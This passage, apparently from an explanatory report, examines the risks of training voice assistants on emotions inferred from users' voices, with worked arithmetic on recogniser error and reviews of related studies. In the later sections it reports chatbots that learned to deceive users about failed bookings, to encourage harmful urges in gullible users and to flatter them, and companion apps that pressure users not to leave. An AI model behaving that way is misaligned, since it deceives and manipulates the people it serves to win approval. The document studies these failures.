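These rewards all score the assistant's speech, not whether the user was pleased, and a developer can calculate them before any user hears it. The developer doesn't have to work out why someone sighed, but a reply can suit a user's tone and still be unhelpful. A model that judges whether a reply suits the user's tone must also identify that tone correctly, which audio language models have often failed to do in tests.

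### Features that companies have released

Amazon's Halo wristband, released in 2020, had a feature called Tone that analysed the pitch and pace of the wearer's voice and reported how they came across, such as calm or frustrated. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the wearer's phone processed the voice samples and then deleted them. Amazon removed the microphone from the next model in 2021 and ended the product line in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026). Tone gave its readings to the wearer, who could ignore any that were wrong, but users can't do this when an assistant acts on a reading without mentioning it.

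Hume AI's voice interface, EVI, uses tone during the conversation. The company's developer documentation, *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, lists measurements of the "tune, rhythm, and timbre" of a user's speech and expression measures for each sentence. EVI also uses tone to judge when the user has finished speaking. In these functions, EVI uses the voice as context for its next reply. Whether someone has finished speaking is easier to check than how they feel, because they will carry on talking if the system is wrong.

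Chinese companies are developing similar features. Yicai's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report from an AI conference in July, describes a move towards AI tutors that adjust their wording and pace to a pupil's changing mood and memories of earlier lessons. The reporter found that background noise and random variations in how people expressed themselves made such systems less accurate.

An expressive assistant doesn't necessarily read emotion from tone. In November 2026, Meta added voice conversations to its Muse app, with an animated avatar that reacts as it listens. WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*, a copy of Meta's press release, describes expressions and gestures that "match the conversation", which an avatar could produce from the words alone.

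### Patents and advertising

In December 2025, Meta also applied for a patent on a system that would infer emotions from a person's voice throughout the day. The US patent office published the application on July 2, 2026. Gil (2026), in *Meta's Social Media Empire Is Under Siege*, and The Hacker News describe it as an application, but The Next Web called it a granted patent.

The system would transcribe a person's speech, infer emotions from the words, tone, pace, sighs and laughter, and log each inference with its time and place. It might then tell the user, "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." But bedtime sighs could have little to do with feelings. A fitness coach in the same application would ease off if the user seemed discouraged and might "admonish" a user who seemed to be slacking. A flat voice could change how the coach treated someone even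 if it didn't reflect how they felt.

The application is evidence that Meta has considered the idea, but not that it has built the system or that the system works. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that no product included it, and Gil quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company's patents often cover concepts that "may or may not be implemented". The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions related filings from Amazon, on tracking emotions through the voice, and Nvidia, on inferring them from audio.

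Hume AI has made the most direct claims about learning from emotion. In 2024 it claimed that EVI learned from users' reactions, and by July 2025 it was advertising that EVI was "optimized for user satisfaction through reinforcement learning for human expression". That phrase could mean at least two things. Hume might have rewarded replies after which real users sounded satisfied, or it might have rewarded speech that sounded suitably expressive to raters or to another model. Only the first would be learning preferences from the emotion in users' voices.

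Hume may have better training data than developers who rely on listeners' labels. VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o Voice Mode* reports that the company used recordings from several cultures, matched with what the speakers said they felt. This could help a model predict what speakers feel, but it doesn't show how accurately EVI does so, or whether its readings are a good guide to users' preferences.

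### Public evidence of training on users' vocal emotion

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that a deployed assistant trains on emotions inferred from its users' voices. Hume comes closest to claiming this in its advertising, but that can't show what the reward was or whether it improved the replies.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes a deployed voice system that learned from conversations with real users, but its developers transcribed the conversations and had a language model judge the replies. Training improved the system's factuality, safety and coherence. Ordinary transcripts leave out tone, so an irritated "fine" would have looked the same as a contented one.

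Companies don't always disclose how they train their products, so some may be training on vocal emotion. This wouldn't require much new technology, because EVI already produces expression measures for each sentence. A developer could store the measures for a user's next sentence as a score for the previous reply.

To find out whether those scores helped, the developer could train two versions of an assistant on the same conversations, one using only the words of users' reactions and the other also using their tone. Users could then compare the two versions' replies without knowing which was which. The developer should ask them directly which replies they prefer, rather than infer it from their voices, because the recogniser's errors in detecting satisfaction during training would probably recur in the test.

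## What misreading does to a learned preference

Even without a deployed system to study, arithmetic can show which errors would only slow an assistant's learning and which would teach it the wrong preference. The worked examples below use invented users, replies, recognisers and numbers. Results from real studies appear with the study's name.

### Rare feelings and false alarms

When a feeling is rare, most reports of it can be false, whether a machine or a person is listening. If users are frustrated in 5% of turns, and a detector catches 80% of those turns but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about 30% of its flags will be right. If every flag lowers the score of the reply before it, about 70% of the penalties will fall on replies that weren't followed by frustration.

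Catching more of the frustrated turns would barely raise the share of alarms that are right. If the detector caught 90% of those turns, 32% of its alarms would be right. Halving the false alarms instead would raise that share to 46%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about estimating how much of a platform's content breaks its rules, also finds that false alarms cause most of the error when the thing being counted is rare.

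Dissatisfaction may be more common than 5%. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. At that rate, 63% of the invented detector's alarms would be right. Real detectors working from text did much worse. The best had an average precision of about 33%, which is roughly the share of its alarms that were right, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Flagging messages at random would score 17.8%. One small language model scored 33% when it read the user's next message and 32% when it read only the assistant's reply, so seeing the user's reaction barely helped.

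### Errors that fall evenly on every reply

Now suppose a developer wants to know which of two replies users like better. Reply A pleases 70% of users and reply B pleases 60%. The recogniser marks each reaction as "pleased" or "not pleased". Its hit rate, t, is the share of pleased reactions that it marks as pleased, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of other reactions that it also marks as pleased. If a reply pleases a share p of users, its observed approval will be

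f + (t − f)p

With t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.54. A still leads, but by four points instead of ten, and a smaller lead takes more data to detect. If users reported their reactions truthfully, the developer would need about 350 reactions to each reply for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the recogniser's labels, the developer would need about 2,400, or seven times as many.

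Training on pairs has a similar effect. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic formula to turn a lead in score into a chance of being preferred. If a share ε of the labels point the wrong way at random, a reply that people prefer with probability P will win with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P. When ε is 0.2, a one-point lead that should win 73% of comparisons wins 64%, so the reward model learns a lead of 0.57. A four-point lead that should win 98% wins 79%, so the model learns a lead of only 1.32. The model still ranks replies in the right order, but it scores terrible replies only slightly below mediocre ones.

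Misreading a user's emotion does more damage than the user's ordinary indecision, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices on close calls. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a rater who is inconsistent about close calls with one who makes random mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike, and so produces "labels that no reward function can explain". A recogniser that misclassifies a delighted user's voice makes the second kind of mistake.

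Experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on ratings chose the better reply in 80% of a benchmark's test pairs when 25% of its training labels were random, in 72% when 75% were, and in 53%, close to chance, when all were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons in which noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, though less closely, and the researchers suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy.

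A systematic error can be harmless if it affects everything equally. The reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* did about as well as before when the researchers shifted the ratings systematically, probably because such a shift leaves most replies in the same order. A recogniser that slightly overestimates every user's cheerfulness would likewise do little harm to a comparison between replies.

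### Errors that depend on the reply

Suppose reply B is chattier, and people tend to answer it in a livelier voice whether or not they found it useful. Recognisers can misclassify liveliness as pleasure, so the false-alarm rate for B rises from 0.3 to 0.45. B now scores 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.60, above A's 0.58, although A still pleases more people. The two replies would tie if B's false-alarm rate were 0.4.

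More data makes this worse. With a few hundred reactions, either reply could come out ahead by chance, but with about 9,500 reactions to each reply, the developer would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of the wrong reply.

To see where the damage comes from, suppose the developer pairs each reaction to A with a reaction to B and drops the pairs where the recogniser gave both reactions the same label. The table shows how often A wins the remaining pairs.

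| What users really felt | A wins, equal false-alarm rates | A wins, higher rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| A pleased, B didn't | 84% | 74% |
| B pleased, A didn't | 16% | 16% |
| Both pleased | 50% | 50% |
| Neither pleased | 50% | 34% |
| All pairs | 54% | 48% |

With true labels, A would win 61% of the pairs in which the reactions differed. The biggest distortion comes from pairs in which neither reply pleased anyone. These pairs should favour neither reply, but the recogniser's labels make them count as evidence for the chattier one.

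Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters which labels are wrong. They trained simulated robots on labels marking which of two movements was preferred, reversed some of those labels, and used a learning method designed to filter out the wrong ones. With 40% of labels reversed at random, a running robot scored 309 on average. When the same share of errors fell on pairs that looked alike and were hard for the reward model to tell apart, it scored 0.04, which means it had learned essentially nothing.

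Errors can also occur where they do little harm. In a pole-balancing task, Li and colleagues trained a learner on labels from a small vision-language model, which got 45.8% of them wrong. The learner still scored far better than it did with random errors at the same rate (an average of −201 compared with −2,237), because most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images. A recogniser's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant would learn from it.

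In most of the settings that Li and colleagues compared, some method without a filter did better than the filter. Filters of this kind look for labels that disagree with what the reward model has learned so far. If the recogniser consistently favours chatty replies, the reward model will learn to favour them too, so the wrong labels will not stand out.

### Errors that depend on the speaker

Recognisers also work much better for some speakers than for others. For one group, the hit rate might be 0.55 and the false-alarm rate 0.45. If reply A pleases 70% of that group and reply B pleases 60%, the observed scores will be 0.52 and 0.51. The recogniser's error rates are the same for both replies, but the developer would need about 39,000 reactions to each reply to detect the difference, roughly 110 times as many as with truthful reports.

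When a company pools its users, such a group can lose even if its members care much more about the outcome. Suppose two groups are the same size. The recogniser reads the first at 0.7 and 0.3, and the second at 0.55 and 0.45.

| | Pleased by A | Pleased by B | Observed score for A | Observed score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group the recogniser reads well | 70% | 60% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Group it reads badly | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
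| Both groups | 60% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.535 |

B pleases more people overall, and the recogniser ranks the replies correctly within each group. But A scores higher when the company combines the groups, because the first group's ten-point preference for A shows up as four points and the second group's 30-point preference for B as only three. A would still come out ahead if the company collected more data from both groups. Giving each group the reply that scored higher within that group would solve the problem here, if the company knew who belonged to which group and had enough reactions from each.

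### Blaming the wrong cause

Even with a perfect emotion recogniser, an assistant could mistake the cause of a feeling. Suppose drivers sigh in 40% of turns in heavy traffic and 10% of turns on a clear road, whatever the assistant says. The assistant gives 80% of its route warnings and 20% of its calendar confirmations in heavy traffic, and the rest on clear roads. Sighs will follow 34% of the warnings and 16% of the confirmations, so an assistant trained to avoid sighs would learn to give fewer warnings.

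The developer could avoid this error by choosing at random between two versions of a warning in the same conditions, so that traffic affects reactions to both equally. Randomising wouldn't fix the problem with the chatty reply, because the reply itself changes people's voices.

A feeling can also outlast the reply that caused it. If one bad answer annoys the driver for the next four turns, the assistant will penalise the three harmless replies that follow as well as the bad one. One of the three may be an apology, so the assistant could learn not to apologise. Scoring the change in her voice instead would reward whatever the assistant said while she was calming down, even though annoyance usually fades by itself.

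Seeing more of the conversation doesn't always prevent a misreading. When Saito and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the assistant's reply as well as the user's next message, its average precision fell from 26% to 20%. In one case, the assistant had explained how to write a search function and the user then pasted in a line of code. The model seems to have mistaken the abrupt change of subject for a complaint. Some other explanations for negative reactions are easier to rule out. Liu and colleagues checked whether negative reactions in chat logs came from the model refusing requests, and found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints.

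Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise a related worry about the people AI companies pay to compare replies. Exhausted or distressed raters might prefer replies that offer immediate comfort, so their labels would partly record their own state. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, and its numbers are illustrative. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points, the overall rate of choosing that reply rises by three percentage points, however many labels the company collects.

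A driver's mood can also make the data look more plentiful than it is. If 20 reactions on one trip have a correlation of 0.3 with each other because the driver was in the same mood throughout, a standard formula for clustered data divides their number by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so they carry about as much information as three independent reactions.

### How training feeds an error back

Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large change in behaviour. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a rise from 50% to 53% in how often a reply wins gives it a lead of about 0.12 in the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty of strength λ that keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, a lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by

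exp(Δr / λ)

With λ = 0.3, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of a chatty reply by about 1.5. If 20% of the assistant's replies are chatty initially, one round of training raises the share to 27%. If the developer keeps collecting new reactions and training the latest version on them, the share reaches 65% after five rounds. This assumes that the bias stays the same. It could shrink if users tired of the chattiness, or grow if a lively assistant made them livelier.

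Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Optimising for a reward makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour correlates with high reward among the model's existing replies, with the highest rewards weighted most heavily. They applied this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took a set of questions that each contained a mistake and, for each question, generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

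They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and rarer on the others. So optimisation strengthens the reward's existing bias, whether towards sycophancy or against it. If the recogniser's false alarms favour cheerful evasions, harder training will produce more of those evasions.

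This search also outdates earlier measurements of the recogniser's accuracy. Suppose the assistant can choose among ten styles that each please 60% of users, with false-alarm rates from 0.25 to 0.45. Their scores will range from 0.52 to 0.60, and training will settle on the style with the highest false-alarm rate. A developer who had measured the average rate across all ten styles would then be relying on too low a figure.

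The loop would be stronger if the developer also retrained the recogniser on its own confident readings. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) analyses models trained with a reward for agreeing with their own most common answer. Greater confidence reduces the error in the reward when that answer is right, but increases it when the answer is wrong.

### Correcting the scores

If the developer knows both error rates, the formula for observed approval can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

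(observed − f) / (t − f)

For the evenly misread replies, this gives (0.58 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 70% for A and (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 60% for B, which are both correct. It still requires seven times the data, because dividing by 0.4 magnifies random error along with the difference.

The correction fails if the developer uses the wrong error rates. When B has a false-alarm rate of 0.45 but the developer assumes 0.3 for both replies, B's corrected score is (0.60 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 75%. The raw scores put B two points ahead of A, and the correction widens that lead to five points.

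Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data when comparing two language models on biology questions, with a third model marking their answers. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates brought the estimate close to zero, but its margin of error was so wide that the estimate was useless. Fiedler recommends checking t − f for each model before trusting a correction. It was 0.09 for one of these two models and 0.38 for the other.

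To learn the error rates, the developer has to ask some users how they felt. Detecting the difference between a false-alarm rate of 0.45 for B and 0.3 for A would take about 160 displeased reactions to each reply. Since B displeases 40% of users and A displeases 30%, the developer would have to ask about 400 users about B and 530 about A. Asking 350 users about each reply would be enough to find out directly which one they preferred.

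Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a corrected machine judgement is more precise than the human answers alone. By their formula, a recogniser would have to correctly identify at least 85% of pleased reactions and 85% of displeased ones to meet that standard, even with unlimited machine labels. None of the seven language models they tested as judges of chatbot replies was accurate enough on one benchmark, though a model was on an easier one. Recognisers do badly on ordinary speech, so a developer who can get honest answers from users should probably use those instead.

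The formula can also give an impossible result, such as an estimated approval of −5% when observed approval is 28% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check of customer-service agents that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the check flagged nothing, no correction to its output could recover those defects.

A similar correction exists for training on pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adjusts the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, to allow for labels that are wrong at a known rate. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, the corrected loss is

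((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. According to the guide, most human labelling has an error rate between 5% and 20%. In the invented example, among pairs in which one reply really pleased the user and the other didn't, the recogniser's labels are wrong for 16% in the group it reads well and 40% in the group it reads badly.

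This version assumes one error rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair from features such as the length of the replies. But Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that when error rates vary from reply to reply, they generally can't be estimated from the noisy labels alone. Those labels can look the same whether users love a reply or it only makes them sound as if they do. Their method estimates the rates using a small set of trustworthy labels, and they report that it beats earlier methods. They suggest getting the trustworthy labels from expert reviewers or repeated annotation, which suits questions such as whether a meeting was moved to the right time, but an expert can't tell whether the driver was satisfied.

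Adding more machine labels also can't make up for having too few trustworthy ones. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a method removes all of the machine's bias, the number of human labels normally limits how low the method's error can go. The paper proposes accepting some bias when the machine seems accurate and relying more on the human labels when it doesn't, which worked better than earlier methods in experiments on language models. An assistant using this approach would still need a good estimate of the recogniser's bias, which would be hardest to get for small groups of users.

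### Ignoring unclear reactions

An assistant doesn't have to draw a conclusion from every reaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) labels developers' satisfaction from their typed messages to a coding assistant. It uses "Cannot Judge" for messages with too little evidence, such as a new error message pasted in without comment. Many spoken replies, including most uses of "fine", probably belong in the same category.

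Suppose the recogniser discards half of all reactions, and on the rest its hit rate is 0.85 and its false-alarm rate 0.15. The developer would need about four times as much data as with truthful reports, counting the discarded reactions, instead of seven times. Discarding half of the data can therefore reduce the total the developer has to collect.

This only works if the recogniser can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Training it on how listeners' votes split can help. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an audio language model this way, and its macro-F1 on podcast speech was 0.301, compared with 0.233 when trained on the most popular label. But the votes record the emotion listeners hear, which may differ from what the speaker feels.

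Ignoring unclear reactions doesn't solve the problem with the chatty reply, because a recogniser is likely to assign high confidence to lively voices. It can also reduce the influence of quiet speakers. If the recogniser ignores 20% of reactions from expressive speakers and 80% from quiet ones, each expressive speaker will count four times as much as each quiet one. The developer could give the remaining reactions from quiet speakers more weight, but those reactions may come from unusual moments when the speakers were very pleased or very upset.

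### Asking the user

The safest use of an inferred feeling may be to decide when to ask a question. With the detector whose alarms are right 30% of the time, an assistant that asks "Was that what you needed?" after 20 alarms will reach a frustrated user about six times. If it asks after 20 random turns, it will do so about once. When an alarm is false, the user answers an unnecessary question, but the assistant doesn't learn anything untrue.

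Because the question is about the reply and not the user's mood, it also addresses the problem that something else may have caused the mood. A driver who is angry about the traffic can still say that the reply was fine.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that treats inferred dissatisfaction in roughly this way. It gives explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down, a weight of 1 and inferred signals a weight of 0.8 or 0.5, then multiplies the weight by its confidence in the signal. A conversation that scores at least 0.7, or that contains an explicit signal, triggers a search for the cause. A signal with a weight of 0.5 can't trigger a search even at full confidence. Tone of voice seems to deserve a weight of at most 0.5, though asking the user a question takes less work than a full search and could have a lower threshold.

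If the assistant asks users a question only after an alarm, their answers can't show which reply users prefer. In the chatty-reply example, the recogniser marks 70% of the people A displeased as "not pleased", but only 55% of those B displeased. The assistant would therefore ask about a smaller share of B's failures, and B would seem to fail less often. To compare replies fairly, the assistant also has to ask after some randomly chosen turns, and the developer should base the comparison on those answers.

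Asking users needn't annoy many of them. The hypothetical comparison needed 350 answers about each reply, or 700 in total. A company with a million users could get them by asking fewer than one user in a thousand, or fewer than one in a hundred if only 10% answered.

Users could also volunteer their opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on a heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's reply. Most users rarely give one, but the researchers chose this signal because it is easy to interpret and correlates with long-term satisfaction. A voice assistant could similarly accept a spoken "good answer". People who volunteer an opinion may differ from those who don't, and some will say "good answer" to be polite, but the driver would at least know that she was giving feedback.

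## Evidence from assistants optimised for users' reactions

Developers have already trained text chatbots on users' reactions, so most of the evidence on the results comes from typed chat, where the reaction is a thumbs-up, a heart or a longer conversation. A voice assistant that learns from how pleased users sound could develop many of the same faults as a chatbot that learns from thumbs-up.

### Chatbots that learned to target suggestible users

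Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made replies like the praised ones more likely and replies like the criticised ones less likely. KTO doesn't need comparisons between replies, so it suits the ratings that companies get free from their users.

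The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations. The researchers designed four settings in which a bad reply could get better feedback than a good one.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
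| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

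At first, every simulated user gave feedback that could reward bad behaviour. Since most real people would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, Williams and colleagues then repeated the first setting with only a small share of such users. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart by a written description of each user, which for the 2% implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

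A developer could easily miss behaviour that affects so few people. A random sample of 50 conversations from this setting would have a 36% chance of including none of the targeted users. The chatbot trained with 2% of such users also scored the same as the original on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking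 instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

The study used simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the setting where users tried something harmful. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad replies, which seems likely, but the study can't show how large that minority is or how quickly a deployed assistant would find those users.

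For voice assistants, the most worrying result may be the false bookings. If an assistant tells the driver that it has moved her meeting when it hasn't, she will sound relieved because she is. Training on her reaction would therefore reward the lie even if the emotion recogniser were perfect. Better recognition could prevent the errors calculated for misread voices, but not this one, because she doesn't yet know that the meeting hasn't moved. The targeting result is harder to apply to voice. A hesitant or anxious voice might serve as the cue that the written descriptions provided, but Williams and colleagues didn't test this.

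Later researchers have worked on measuring such behaviour. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health questions with people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change, and some of the decisions had real stakes. Developers need both measurements because how often a model uses a tactic does not reliably show how well the tactic works.

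### Training on hearts from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, then used it to train the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real, randomly assigned users. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%.

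Users had given hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. If the rate was similar in this test, a 28% rise means roughly one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. The test therefore provides little information about whether everyone else liked the new version.

The side effects were easier to see. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Helpfulness fell further when the heart reward had more weight. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. When hearts had too much weight, the chatbot started ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation happily, so the chatbot seems to have learned to imitate those situations.

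Warm goodbyes would probably cause the same problem in a voice assistant. People tend to sound friendly when they say goodbye, whatever they thought of the conversation. An assistant trained on users' tone could then learn to end conversations early, or to sound affectionate when ending them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback contributed to a bad update of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company released a new version of its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025. It reported that this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

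The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the model's data was, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

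OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes, and nobody outside the company can repeat the training. The account is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to such a failure, but weaker evidence that it was the main cause.

OpenAI's explanation of why it missed the problem may be more useful to other developers. The new model generally did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

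The A/B test relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, so it could miss the same problems. A developer who trained a voice assistant on how pleased users sounded would need a measure that doesn't depend on their approval, such as whether the assistant had told the driver the truth about her calendar. OpenAI says it now treats this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

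### Warmer models make more mistakes

Meta's chatbot became bubblier as it became less helpful, but its training had changed several things at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, isolated the effect of a warm manner. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm models factual questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

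The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general-knowledge ones. These increases were substantial, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the four sets of questions.

| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
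| A statement that the user is sad | 11.9 points |
| A statement of admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |

Users' anger or happiness made no significant difference to the gap in errors between the warm models and the originals. When a question included both a feeling and a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the originals'. A warm model is therefore more likely than the original to agree with a user who says she feels low and thinks the Earth is flat.

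Ibrahim and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Training itself can damage a model, so they trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length the gap was still 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one on general knowledge. A developer relying on those tests would probably not notice the loss of accuracy.

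None of these models learned from users' reactions. They are relevant to preference learning because users may reward warmth, as they seem to have done at Meta, and warmer models may then make more errors. Each step has some support, but no study described here has tested both together.

The experiment also presented sadness in writing. Audio language models often make little use of tone, so a sad voice with neutral words might affect them less. But some assistants run a separate emotion recogniser and pass its label to the language model as text. The model would then receive a written statement that the user is sad, much like the ones in the experiment, even when the recogniser was wrong.

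### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some companies earn more when people talk for longer. Companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, usually make money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. Two hundred times for each app, they had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the responses.

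| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and 31.2% including it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting at having more to say, and describing physically holding the user back.

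The researchers then tested whether these tactics worked on people. They had 1,161 adults chat by text with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five pressure tactics. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said there was one more thing it wanted to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded with them not to leave because it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds. All five tactics increased the time spent, the number of messages and the number of words.

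Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished message, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the pressure tactics. In about 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in about 43% they were polite about it. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the companion had just described grabbing their arm.

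In another experiment, these tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured only the next few minutes of use would count the tactics as a success, even though it might lose the customer later.

De Freitas and colleagues examined the apps' output but not how the companies built the apps. The lines could have come from training on engagement, from designers' instructions, or from stories and role-play in the models' training data. The experiment shows that optimising for engagement would reward these lines, but the audit doesn't show that optimising for users' reactions produced them.

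Tone of voice would be a better signal than time spent if it revealed when a user was staying out of anger, but recognisers can mistake one excited feeling for another. Even a perfect recogniser would probably classify a curious "sure, what is it?" as pleasant, so a reward based on tone would be least likely to catch the most effective tactic in the experiment. Polite users would also be a problem, because they would sound friendly while trying to leave.

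### A month of talking to ChatGPT

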